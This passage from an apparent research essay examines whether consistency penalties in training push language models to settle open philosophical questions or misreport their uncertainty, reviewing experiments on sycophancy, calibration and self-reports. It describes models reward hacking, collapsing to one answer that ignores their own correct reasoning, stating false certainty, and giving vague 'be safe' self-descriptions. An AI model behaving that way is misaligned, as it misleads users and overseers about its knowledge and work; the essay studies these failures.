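The model rejects the third thesis because its training gave that thesis slightly less support than the others. If the credences in the second and third theses were swapped, the model would become a compatibilist instead. A six-point difference could easily come from the mix of authors in the training data, or from the style of the tester's question, which moved a model's credence from 0.2 to 0.8 in Dragonevskiy's example.

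Support in the training data is still some evidence for a thesis, since the people who wrote the texts often had reasons for what they wrote. If the model's credences are reasonable, the third thesis is the most likely of the three to be false, but it is still probably true.

It may also be the member that experts are least willing to give up. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, polled 1,785 philosophers for its 2020 *Survey Results*. Of those who answered the question about free will, 59 per cent accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 19 per cent libertarianism and 11 per cent the view that there is no free will. The model in the example would end up with the least popular of these three solutions. That solution could still be right, but the model would have reached it without any reason that could persuade philosophers who disagree.

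The order of the questions can matter too. If a model answers all three in one conversation and says yes whenever it can without contradicting itself, it will deny whichever thesis comes last. Kyburg criticised a rule for lottery tickets because it depended on order in the same way.

A developer who tried to improve the choice by also rewarding answers that people find plausible might instead teach the model the views of whoever was judging it, or teach it to argue well for whatever it had already settled on. People who start out confused about philosophy can come to find incompatible views plausible, depending on what they read first and whom they talk to. The analytic, continental and non-Western traditions have all convinced intelligent people. It seems safer to train the model to reason in some other way and use plausibility only to look for mistakes, since a model has less opportunity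 to exploit a test it isn't trained on.

### What happens to unstable and stable behaviour

The closest experimental evidence concerns misbehaviour rather than philosophy. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani made 108 misaligned models by training open models to misbehave in one of four ways. They then applied seven consistency methods. In most of these, the model writes answers, a program selects or revises them, and the model trains on the results. For example, one method keeps the answer the model is most confident in, and another keeps an answer only if it agrees with the model's answer in a different format.

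| Fault | Runs | Share of runs in which the fault decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment: broad misbehaviour after training on a narrow set of bad examples | 160 | 72% |
| Reward hacking: exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | 175 | 63% |
| Spurious correlations: relying on irrelevant cues in the training data | 173 | 50% |
| Sycophancy: agreeing with users who are wrong | 174 | 25% |

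In the sycophancy test, a user might suggest that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6. Models trained for consistency usually became more likely to agree with the wrong answer.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens stable behaviour and weakens behaviour that varies. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, whereas the reward hacking took many forms. When two models of different sizes wrote training answers to the same prompts, their answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

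A control experiment supports only part of this explanation. The researchers trained some models on a single answer to each prompt, without scoring or selection. Reward hacking still fell in 70 per cent of these runs, so much of the improvement may come from training a model on its own writing. Sycophancy hardly changed, falling by 0.7 percentage points on average, whereas it rose by 4.2 points under one of the consistency methods and 7.8 under another. Selection therefore seems to have made sycophancy worse, and a consistency penalty would add selection to ordinary training.

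The effect also depended on the kind of model. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1, which had learned only to predict text. In the instruction-tuned versions, which developers had trained further to act as assistants, the average change was −0.2 points.

Applying these results to philosophical views is an inference. If views behave as sycophancy did, a view that a model expresses under almost every wording of a question will become more fixed, and one that it expresses under only some wordings will fade, whether or not either is true. But most of the methods compared several answers to the same prompt, while the free-will cluster involves different questions connected by logic. The result for instruction-tuned models gives some reason to expect a smaller effect in finished chatbots. The reassurance is limited because instruction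 tuning made little difference to the other three faults, and nobody has shown that views about free will behave more like sycophancy than like those faults.

Africa and Mani also prove a result that developers could use before training. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to contain it, and less common if they are less likely to. For an open question, a developer could check whether the answers that a method scores higher lean towards one side. In the experiments, the relation between scores and faults was usually too weak to explain the changes, so passing this check would not guarantee that training left the model's views unchanged.

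### Simulated philosophers

Another experiment deals with philosophy directly, but without a consistency penalty. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, gave seven language models the profiles of 277 real philosophers, including their specialisms and where they had studied. The models had to predict how each philosopher would answer the 100 questions in the PhilPapers survey.

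The simulated philosophers disagreed much less than the real ones. On a scale where 0 means rejecting a view and 1 means accepting it, the real answers to a question had an average variance of 0.062, while the models' answers had variances between 0.026 and 0.043. On ten of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave every philosopher the same answer. Whether there are true contradictions was among the five questions that the models predicted worst.

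The models also relied on stereotypes. In the full survey, the strongest correlation between a philosopher's background and a view was 0.29. In GPT-5.1's answers it was 0.93, because the model assigned a biological theory of personal identity to almost anyone who specialised in the philosophy of biology.

Shi and Haupt then trained one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, to prefer philosophers' real answers to the opposite answers. This reduced the distance between the model's overall pattern of correlations across questions and the human pattern by 60 per cent. But the answers also became less varied, and the number of questions on which every simulated philosopher agreed rose from 7 to 15. Training can therefore make a model's views fit together more like a human philosopher's while reducing the disagreement between the philosophers it simulates.

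The study's design may explain part of the lost disagreement. The researchers set the models to give their single likeliest answer each time. If a model's probabilities implied that 60 per cent of some group accepted a view, its answers could then show all of them accepting it. The real philosophers had also answered only 19 per cent of the questions on average, mostly in areas they knew, where they may disagree more. But simulations of the general public lose disagreement too. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares simulated answers with the World Values Survey, an international poll, and finds that the simulated answers kept only about a quarter of the real spread of opinion.

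This evidence shows that models easily misjudge how much philosophers disagree, and a model would need that information to recognise that a question is open. It doesn't measure models' own views on contradictions or free will.

### How open the paradoxes are

Philosophers are divided on the source of vagueness. In the PhilPapers survey, 1,431 of them answered a question about it and could choose more than one answer. Fifty-two per cent accepted or leaned towards a semantic view, on which vagueness comes from the meanings of words, as Fine holds. Twenty-four per cent chose an epistemic view like Williamson's, and 21 per cent a metaphysical view, on which the world itself is vague. If a model flatly stated any one of these views as the answer, its answer would be one that about half the respondents or more did not choose.

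Philosophers agree more about true contradictions. Of 925 respondents, 71 per cent thought them impossible, 12 per cent thought that some exist, and 5 per cent thought them possible but not actual. A model that firmly rejected Priest's view would agree with most philosophers. But rejecting it rules out only one answer to the liar paradox. Those who do so must still give up either the truth rule or a principle of classical logic. On a separate question about logic, 54 per cent of those who answered favoured classical logic and 26 per cent favoured non-classical.

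A penalty could make a model settle on an exact boundary for a vague word, as well as on a theory of vagueness. Suppose a tester asks whether a pile is a heap at every size from 10,000 grains down to none, and accepts only yes or no. The model's answers have to change from yes to no somewhere. If the tester penalises it for answering differently when a question is reworded, the change has to come at the same number each time. The model might always call 4,217 grains a heap but never 4,216. Fine would object that neither answer is true for a borderline pile. Even Williamson, who thinks there is a boundary, would object that the model cannot know where it is.

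In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) call this kind of mistake ambiguity collapse. It occurs when a language model settles on one of a term's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally work out what the term means. Their definition also covers vague words. In one of their examples, a school district in Iowa had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" and used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue in 2023.

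They sort the risks into three levels. The first is the thinking process, because someone who receives a finished answer may not consider the alternatives. The second is the answer, which may leave out reasonable interpretations or force a definite label on a borderline case. The third is the wider community, where a model's interpretation can become the default as people reuse its output, and different models may all resolve a term in the same way.

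The paper is a conceptual analysis and doesn't measure how often any of this happens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model must often choose one interpretation to be useful. For example, someone who asks for help tidying a pile of sand doesn't need an explanation of the sorites paradox. The risk is greater when someone asks the philosophical question itself, because the disagreement is then part of what they need to know.

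### Truths about values

In the cases so far, at least one member of each inconsistent set is false, on every view except dialetheism. Some philosophers think ethics is different. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz 2025) starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that truths form a connected web and lies don't fit into it. If so, a model could use consistency to correct errors and fill gaps in its training data. This works well for geography. A model that has learned that Paris is west of Prague can infer that Prague is east of Paris, and can reject a text that puts Prague further west.

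Queloz argues that truths about what is valuable need not form a single consistent system. He draws on value pluralism, a view he associates especially with Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams. According to pluralists, there are many distinct values, some of them conflict by their nature, and there is no common scale for weighing them. For example, when someone is asked what she thought of a friend's terrible play, truthfulness and kindness can require opposite answers.

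On this account, two conflicting beliefs about geography are evidence of a mistake, and a person should become less confident until she finds it, whereas two conflicting beliefs about values may both be correct. She still has to decide what to do, but overruling one of those beliefs doesn't show that it is false. If she lies to spare her friend's feelings, she can reasonably regret the lie and later make up for it. Queloz concludes that filtering a model's ethical views for consistency would distort its picture of ethics. A penalty would then remove a truth from the model's views, but in the free-will case it only risked doing so.

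Queloz acknowledges that the major ethical theories offer ways to resist this. Utilitarians hold that there is only one basic obligation, to bring about the most well-being or satisfaction, so every apparent conflict has an answer in principle. Kantians hold that nobody can have an obligation she is unable to fulfil, so if she cannot be both truthful and kind, at most one of these was a real obligation. In the PhilPapers survey, 63 per cent of respondents accepted the principle behind the Kantian argument, that "ought" implies "can", and 28 per cent rejected it.

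There is also an objection that pluralists could accept. The statements "Honesty is a reason not to lie to him" and "Kindness is a reason to lie to him" conflict about what to do, but both can be true, so they are not inconsistent. Queloz himself describes conflicts this way, saying that a person ought to do something in light of one value and ought not to do it in light of another. The two statements look like a contradiction only if the qualifications are dropped. A careful consistency check would not flag the qualified statements, and models can produce them. Queloz describes a system called Kaleido, which takes a situation such as lying to protect a friend's feelings and lists the values for and against.

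His argument therefore works better as a warning about badly written checks than as a reason to exempt ethics from consistency. A check that reduces every ethical question to yes or no would cause the damage he describes. The objection does not refute his other point. If truths about values support one another less than truths about geography do, enforcing consistency will correct fewer mistakes in ethics, and passing all the checks will be weaker evidence that a model is right.

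### Why settling early may do little harm

Supporters of the penalty can reply that the free-will example works only if the tester demands yes-or-no answers. If the tester asks for credences, the model can give 0.70, 0.68 and 0.62, and no penalty applies. Even a model that starts out incoherent doesn't have to take a side. Suppose its credences are 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, which add up to 2.25, above the limit of 2 for three theses that can't all be true. The nearest coherent credences are about 0.72, 0.67 and 0.62, so the model can pass the check and still give each thesis a credence above 0.5.

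This is a very good reply for free will, as long as the stated credences are the model's real ones. It works less well for the liar paradox, because the usual laws of probability assume classical logic and so rule out the truth rule for L. A penalty based on those laws would settle a large part of the question by pushing a model towards Williamson's solution and away from Field's and Priest's.

A second reply is that an early answer need not be final. Philosophers often adopt a position to see where it leads, and a developer can retrain a model when better arguments appear. But the penalty can make revision harder. Suppose the model now denies free will, and new arguments change its credences to 0.70, 0.60 and 0.70. Compatibilism would then be the best consistent position, with a total of 1.80 against 1.60 for the model's present answers. To reach it, the model has to change its answers to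 both the second and third theses. If it changes only its answer to the third, it says yes to all three again and incurs the penalty. If it changes only its answer to the second, it denies both, and its total falls to 1.40. Training may be random enough for the model to get past this obstacle, but a model without the penalty would not face it.

People are also slow to revise their views. Among philosophers who took part in both the 2009 and 2020 surveys, overall views hardly changed on most questions. But people usually remember the arguments for views they gave up, and training on yes-or-no answers doesn't specifically reward a model for keeping those arguments available.

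The most persuasive reply is that philosophy has made much of its progress because people refused to tolerate conflicts between beliefs. Russell's letter to Frege led to modern set theory, and the liar paradox led to Tarski's work on truth. A model under no pressure to repair its views might never look for a solution.

Yet the best repairs usually came from new ideas, and the penalty rewards any repair, even a bad one. The second volume of Frege's main work was at the printer when Russell's letter arrived, and he quickly added an appendix with an amended axiom. The amendment blocked Russell's contradiction, but later logicians, including W. V. Quine in 1955, showed that the amended system is still contradictory if there are at least two objects. The lasting repairs took years and replaced much more of the system. In the free-will case, the new idea might be a distinction between two senses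 of "free" that makes the second thesis true in one sense and the third true in the other. A model that can only answer yes or no to three fixed sentences gets no credit for finding this distinction.

Progress has also depended on philosophers giving up different principles. Some rejected the truth rule, some the law of excluded middle and some explosion, so philosophers learned what each choice would involve. A single model trained with one penalty would make the same choice in every conversation, and other developers' models might well make it too if they were trained with similar data and checks.

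## Would a penalty make models misreport their uncertainty?

In the free-will example, the penalty led a model to deny that people ever act freely, although it assigned a 62 per cent probability to their sometimes doing so. The same can happen to a model with the preface author's credences if a tester asks it for a yes or no on each of the 300 claims and on whether the book contains an error. Suppose the rest of training rewards each answer by its probability. The model can make its answers consistent by denying the error, which lowers its expected score by about 0.90, or by denying any single claim, which lowers it by 0.98. A large enough penalty therefore trains the model to deny the error, although it assigns a 95 per cent probability to there being one.

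In both cases the model's report changes but its confidence stays the same. A penalty could instead change the confidence, so that the model's credence in free will really falls to 0.1 and its denial is sincere. Or the model could answer vaguely, saying that everything depends on what we mean by "free". That answer is sometimes right, and it conflicts with nothing else the model says, but a model that has learned it to avoid penalties will give it whether or not it is right.

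To tell these outcomes apart, a researcher needs a measure of confidence besides the answer being tested. She can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, count how often it says yes when she repeats the question, or read the probability it gives to the word "yes" before it answers. These measures may disagree. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that the confidence a model puts into words may reflect learned rhetoric rather than its internal uncertainty.

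A model may not have one stable credence for its report to match. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models for the probabilities of related future events, such as whether a film would pass various scores on a review site. When asked about each event in a separate conversation, the models broke most of the tested rules of probability in more than half of the cases. When asked about the events in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10 per cent of cases and Gemma 4 31B in one case out of 30. Filbry and colleagues suggest that the models have learned the rules but don't hold a common set of beliefs across conversations. If so, a "misreport" is a mismatch between what a model states and how it otherwise behaves, and a penalty may create a credence as much as it distorts one.

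### Rewarding agreement between samples

The simplest distortion comes from asking a model the same yes-or-no question twice and penalising it if the answers differ. Suppose it says yes with probability *p* each time. The answers differ if the first is yes and the second no, which has a probability of *p*(1 − *p*), or the other way round, which has the same probability. The chance of disagreement is therefore

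2*p*(1 − *p*)

| Chance of answering yes | Chance that two answers disagree |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 0 |

If a model says yes 60 per cent of the time because its credence is 0.6, anyone who repeats the question often enough can work out that credence. Yet the model receives almost the maximum penalty. Moving *p* away from 0.5 in either direction lowers the penalty, so the pressure stops only when *p* reaches 0 or 1.

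A counterweight helps less than one might expect. Suppose training also charges the model for moving away from its original 0.6, by the square of the distance, and gives disagreement a weight of *λ*. The total charge is

(*p* − 0.6)² + 2*λp*(1 − *p*)

and for weights up to 0.4 it is smallest when *p* = (0.6 − *λ*)/(1 − 2*λ*). With *λ* at 0.2 the model moves to 0.67, with *λ* at 0.3 it moves to 0.75, and at 0.4 or above it always says yes.

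*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result for a popular reward given to a model for matching its own most common answer. Training drives the probability of that answer to 1, whether or not the answer is correct.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tried this reward on a mathematics model. They had the model write 32 solutions to each problem and rewarded those that reached the most common answer. With two of the three sets of training problems, the model's best results on new problems roughly matched those of a model trained on the correct answers. With the third set, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as agreement between the solutions jumped. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. They point out that giving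 the same answer to every problem is an optimal strategy under this reward.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of a model whose final answer contradicted its own reasoning. A small model trained on science problems with the same reward had to work out how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water. Its working reached the correct figure, 68.4 grams, but its final answer was 0, which it also gave for a problem about a spinning wheel. All its attempts agreed on 0, so it received the full reward.

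According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is still unclear when such training works. It can help in mathematics because a capable model's most common answer is right more often than a randomly chosen one, so making the model more decisive also makes it more accurate. But even when researchers trained a model on correct answers in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), adding a term that narrowed the spread of its outputs made it more overconfident. On an open philosophical question, nobody knows whether the most common answer is right, so such training would probably narrow the spread of a model's answers with no known gain in accuracy.

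This distortion arises only when the model is asked for a yes or no. If the model instead states a credence of 0.6 every time, its answers agree and it gets no penalty, but it would also get no penalty for stating 0.95 every time.

### Penalties that leave the spread alone

A tester who wants to know whether wording affects a model's answers can avoid punishing honest spread. Suppose the model says yes with probability *p* to one wording of a question and *r* to another. If the tester takes one answer to each, the chance that they disagree is

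*p*(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *p*) = (*p* − *r*)² + *p*(1 − *p*) + *r*(1 − *r*)

The first term on the right comes from the change of wording, and the other two come from the spread of the model's answers within each wording. With *p* at 0.7 and *r* at 0.5, the total is 0.50, of which the change of wording accounts for 0.04. A penalty on the difference between the model's average answers applies only to that 0.04.

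The tester must average over many samples and subtract the part of the difference due to chance, as Oesterheld did with his ratings of arguments. Otherwise models would still be penalised somewhat for being uncertain. With 20 answers to each wording, a model that says yes 60 per cent of the time to both would receive an average penalty of about 0.024, which it could avoid by becoming certain.

A penalty that leaves honest spread alone doesn't necessarily protect it. A model that answers yes 60 per cent of the time to both wordings passes, and so does one that always answers yes to both. The rule that credences in a claim and its negation must add up to 1 has the same limitation, because 0.6 and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.99 and 0.01 all satisfy it. A model can therefore move from modest confidence to near-certainty, or to giving 0.5 for everything, without being penalised.

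### Dragonevskiy's training experiments

Dragonevskiy found models doing this in experiments from September 2026. He used a version of Qwen2.5 that is tiny by current standards, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Some runs trained only on factual yes-or-no questions with known answers. Others trained on the same questions with an added penalty equal to a trader's guaranteed profit from Dutch books against the model. The trader looked for credences in a statement and its negation that did not add up to 1, and for different credences in the same statement when it was posed as a Russian yes-or-no question and as an English true-or-false one.

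A later experiment added an anchor, a Brier penalty on the model's credence in any statement in these checks whose truth value was known. The table gives averages across runs. Incoherence is half the amount by which the sum of the two credences differs from 1, so the untrained model's 0.237 could come from credences of about 0.75 and 0.72. The last column covers questions that require chaining several comparisons.

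| Training | Runs | Incoherence over negation | Correct on facts | Correct on chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.237 | 55% | 72% |
| Facts only | 4 | 0.331 | 86% | 95% |
| Facts and penalty | 4 | 0.003 | 79% | 70% |
| Facts only, later experiment | 10 | 0.282 | 83% | 94% |
| Facts, penalty and anchor | 10 | 0.0015 | 85% | 91% |

Without the anchor, the penalty almost eliminated incoherence over negation, but the averages hide large differences in accuracy between the four runs. In one, the model became coherent and still got 98 per cent of the chains right. In two others, its accuracy on chains fell to the level of guessing. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse, both of which satisfy the rule about negation perfectly. In one, the model gave every statement a credence of 0.5. In the other, its credences were extreme and fitted together, but had little to do with what was true.

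With the anchor, eight of the ten runs passed. Of the other two, one clearly got worse and the other missed the required 85 per cent on chains by one point. The penalty also contributed, since the anchor alone reduced incoherence over negation only to 0.118 and did nothing to reconcile the Russian and English answers.

The balance between the two terms was delicate. When Dragonevskiy used the same settings on a model with 7 billion parameters, one of four runs collapsed and another narrowly missed the required standard. Four further runs, with either a weaker penalty or a stronger anchor, avoided both problems. Those runs are too few to show which settings are best, but they suggest that the collapse is avoidable.

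The untrained 7-billion-parameter model shows why a low incoherence score is weak evidence of honest uncertainty. Its median incoherence was 0.0001, but it was nearly certain of almost everything. In every type of check, at least nine in ten of its answers were roughly equivalent to credences of at least 0.95 or at most 0.05. A model that is certain of everything passes most checks automatically, and the median doesn't show where this one failed. On comparisons of mountain heights and river lengths, its typical incoherence was between 0.43 and 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5. It must often have been almost sure that a statement and its negation were both true or both false, or have given opposite answers to two paraphrases. SmolLM3, a model from another family, was much more confident about real subjects than invented ones, so this kind of overconfidence is not inevitable.

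### Philosophy without an anchor

Dragonevskiy could diagnose these failures because his questions, about capitals, rivers and the ages of famous people, had known answers. He used those answers to anchor the credences, choose the best version of the model from each run, and identify the runs that had collapsed. A developer who applied the same penalty to questions about vagueness or free will would have no known answers to use. The penalty would give the same score to a run that ended with a credence of 0.5 in every theory, one that ended with 0.99 in a consistent set of theories, and one that ended with well-judged credences.

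Mixing in factual questions as an anchor might not prevent a collapse, because the runs that collapsed were already training on facts with known answers. They lacked an anchor on the statements the penalty was checking, and philosophy cannot supply one for such statements. Dragonevskiy left some statements unanchored in the later experiment because they concerned invented people and objects. The model has no information about these, so a credence of about 0.5 is plainly the honest one. The existence of true contradictions has no comparable figure, since well-informed people could defend 0.02 or 0.4.

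The experiment closest to philosophy rewarded good arguments instead of consistency. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) collected 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels and had a small Google model argue each one from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory. The model wrote eight arguments at a time and judged them against one another, and training rewarded the winners. The researchers then tested the model on other moral questions.

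| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous case changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice to users is hedged or indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became steadier and much more decisive, but its judgement did not improve. It recognised ambiguity in the ambiguous cases slightly more often, 19.1 per cent of the time compared with 16.0 per cent before. This is better explained by a change in how the model talks than by a change in how sure it is, though the study did not measure its credences. Because the model was rewarded for argument, we cannot tell from the results what a consistency penalty would do. They do show that a model could score well on a check on the order of the options merely because it had stopped hedging.

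De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also tried showing the model four worked examples instead of training it. Its verdicts became steadier still, with only 2.1 per cent changing, but it declared 32 of 587 clear-cut cases impossible to resolve, up from 5. A test of stability will not discourage such refusals, because a model can refuse to choose as consistently as it can choose.

### Training models to state calibrated confidence

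If a penalty on inconsistency cannot keep reports honest, a developer can train for honest reports directly. A calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right 70 per cent of the time. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model give an answer and its confidence *q* in that answer. The model earned 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty on *q*.

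Both parts are necessary. Under the Brier penalty alone, a model could score perfectly by giving absurd answers with a confidence of 0. With the extra point, a model whose answer has a probability *p* of being correct, and which reports *p* honestly, expects

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*²

which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The model therefore does best by giving its best answer and stating its real confidence.

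Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the paragraphs so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. The table gives the calibration error, which is roughly the average gap between the model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that were right.

| Training | Same kind of question | Six other sets of questions |
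|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward for correct answers and calibration | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward reduced accuracy on the training task by less than one percentage point. On the other sets of questions, the ordinary reward made calibration worse than before any training. This is some evidence that developers already push models towards false certainty without any consistency penalty.

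Calibration training also improved consistency, although the reward never compared one answer with another. When the model gave several rival answers to a question like those it had trained on, its confidence in them added up to about 1. On unfamiliar questions the total exceeded 1, but by less than it did for the model trained only on correctness. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the model may still be highly confident in several answers that contradict one another.

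This method needs an answer key from outside the model. Pres and colleagues treat calibration as a kind of consistency between a model's behaviour and its description of itself, but they point out that a model cannot compute whether its own answers are correct.

### Making self-descriptions match behaviour

A model's reports can also be accurate in the sense that they describe what the model actually does, which can be checked without an answer key. In *Self-CTRL*, some of the same researchers (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trained models to report accurately in this sense. In one experiment, a model learned to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each with a different bias towards heads or tails. For half of the coins, it also learned to state the bias. For another 40, the researchers compared the bias it stated with the flips it produced, and rewarded it when the two matched. On the remaining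 ten, the match between stated bias and behaviour rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. This was about as high as for a model that had been told the true biases of the 40 coins.

One could apply the same method to philosophy. A tester would ask a model many times whether insects are conscious, then train it to report the proportion of yes answers as its confidence. This would bring the model's stated confidence into line with its answers, and any variation that reflects real uncertainty would remain as long as the training did not change the answers.

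A model's answers, however, may not vary with its credence. The model in the free-will example answered yes to every thesis it gave a probability above 0.5. If it always does this, it says yes 100 per cent of the time to a thesis with a credence of 0.62, and the method would train it to report certainty. The coin task did not have this problem because the model had to produce heads in the right proportion.

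In the second experiment in *Self-CTRL*, the researchers asked a model to describe which kinds of request it would refuse, and rewarded descriptions that fitted its actual responses. In early attempts, models often ended up reporting that they followed the principle "be safe" in every situation, which is vague enough to fit almost any response. This is a clear example of the over-cautious agreement that Pres and colleagues had warned of. The researchers fixed it by requiring each description to specify what the model would do, what it would not do and under what conditions. They also used a panel of AI judges with different ethical outlooks, since these judges would tend to disagree about whether a response complied with a vague rule.

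The fix worked well. Another model read the descriptions and wrote requests that they implied the first model would refuse. The first model refused only 36 per cent of such requests before training, but 92 per cent afterwards. Vagueness is harder to test in philosophical answers, because no one can observe whether a model complies with the view that free will depends on what we mean by "free". A checker could still require the model to list the meanings and give a credence for each.

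### Whether calibration carries over to philosophy

Supporters of this kind of training can answer that if calibration is a general skill, a model could learn it on questions with known answers in mathematics, history and science, then use it on philosophical questions that nobody can grade. People seem to do something like this. Someone who has often been wrong about arguments that felt conclusive may become more careful with such arguments in every subject.

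There is evidence for the reply. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports on a small model whose calibration training used only mathematics. On obscure factual questions, it got very few right, but its confidence was about as well calibrated as that of much larger models of the time. A model can achieve that on hard questions by giving every answer low confidence, but this one also did well on a measure of whether its confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The paper describes calibration as a transferable "meta-skill". In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025), training on school mathematics problems improved calibration on harder mathematics and on science questions.

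Other results are less encouraging. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), training on the correct answers to trivia questions lost its advantage over other methods when the questions became biomedical. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that signals of confidence in models' internal activity did not carry over reliably between factual recall, logic and mathematics. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), which estimates confidence with a separate program, found that transfer worked best between tasks that called for similar kinds of thinking. Damani and colleagues' own results are mixed. Their trained model's calibration error on unfamiliar questions was 0.21, about half the untrained model's but seven times its own error on familiar questions.

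Philosophy is probably further from all these subjects than they are from one another. In factual recall, a model can learn that a name it gives consistently is usually right, and in mathematics it can check its steps. Neither cue helps much with the sorites, where every step looks fine but the conclusion is absurd. A model can also argue fluently for both Williamson's view and Fine's, so how easily it finds arguments for a view is little evidence of whether that view is true. Some of the skill might still carry over, such as noticing that an argument depends on an undefended premise. Training on checkable questions closer to philosophy, such as whether an argument is valid or what a theory implies, seems the most promising way to encourage this.

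Nobody can directly measure whether a model's calibration has carried over to open questions, because the rate of correct answers to those questions is unknown. A developer can only look for signs of failure. Suppose a model trained in this way gives its credences in three incompatible theories of vagueness in separate conversations. If the credences add up to 1.6, its calibration has not carried over. A total of 1 is less informative, because the calibration may have carried over or the model may instead have settled on 0.98 for one theory and 0.01 for each of the others.

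## Which forms of penalty leave room for rational inconsistency

A tester can score the same answers in several ways, and the choice makes a great difference to someone who has good reasons for an inconsistency. There are five main designs:

- A blanket penalty applies to any inconsistent set of yes-or-no answers.
- A small-set penalty applies to yes-or-no answers only when a few of them are enough to produce the inconsistency.
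- A credence penalty ignores yes-or-no answers and scores credences by their distance from the nearest coherent ones.
- An interval penalty lets the model state a range, such as 0.3 to 0.6, and applies only when no coherent credences fit inside the ranges.
- A penalty with an exemption applies to any inconsistency that the model has not acknowledged.

The table applies each design to four respondents. The first is the preface author with her 301 beliefs. The second is certain about both ends of the long sorites and at least 99 per cent sure of every step. The third is drawn to all three statements of the short sorites, and the fourth accepts both classical logic and the truth rule for the liar sentence L. "Yes" means a credence of at least 0.95, so a set counts as small if it has fewer than 20 members. The model may also answer "unsure".

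| Penalty | Preface | Long sorites | Short sorites | Liar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Small-set | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies | Applies |
| Credence | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies if the three credences total more than 2 | Applies unless the truth rule for L gets 0 |
| Interval | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies if the lower ends total more than 2 | Applies if the range for the truth rule excludes 0 |
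| With exemption | Applies only if unacknowledged | Applies only if unacknowledged | Applies only if unacknowledged | Applies only if unacknowledged |

### Counting the statements in conflict

Under a blanket penalty, the preface author has to change something. Makinson (2012) considers the author's options in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*. She could drop the preface, but that would mean ignoring her experience. She could cut claims from the book, but cutting one would not help, because the other 299 would still probably include an error. To bring the chance of an error below 5 per cent, she would have to cut all but five, since 0.99⁵ is about 0.951. Or she could recheck everything, which Makinson recommends doing for as long as she can manage.

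He suggests that she may then keep the inconsistency if even the smallest inconsistent subset of her beliefs is large and removing the inconsistency would have significant drawbacks. He gives no figure for "large" and thinks any exact cutoff would be partly a matter of convention.

A small-set penalty turns his first criterion into a rule. The size limit derived earlier supplies a cutoff, provided the tester has fixed the confidence required for a yes. In the free-will example, the model answered yes to any statement in which its confidence was above 0.5. At that threshold it can reasonably accept three statements that cannot all be true, so the penalty should apply only to contradictory pairs. At a threshold of 0.95, it would have answered "unsure" to all three.

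Allowing the answer "unsure" also matters for the long sorites. If a tester asks about every pile and every step and demands yes or no, the model must at some point call one pile a heap and the next one not a heap. If it also accepts the step between them, those three answers conflict. Now suppose the tester allows "unsure", and the model's credence that a pile is a heap falls evenly from 1 at 10,000 grains to 0 at zero grains. The model can then answer yes down to 9,500 grains, no from 500 downwards and "unsure" in between, and no small set of its answers conflicts.

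A penalty that applies only to small inconsistent sets of statements can still miss answers that nobody should defend. Suppose 100 people apply for 19 places, and a model says of each applicant, in a separate conversation, that she will get one. Any 19 of these answers can be true together, so the smallest inconsistent subset has 20 members and the penalty doesn't apply. But at most 19 of the 100 answers can be true, so coherent credences in them add up to at most 19 and cannot all be above 0.19.

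In 2002, the logician Kevin Knight proposed measuring inconsistency by this number, the highest credence that all the members of a set can share. *Probabilistic Entailment on First Order Languages and Reasoning with Inconsistencies* (Rafiee Rad, 2022) formally defines the measure. A consistent set scores 1, and a minimal inconsistent set scores the limit given earlier for its size, such as 0.5 for a contradictory pair and 0.997 for the preface author's beliefs.

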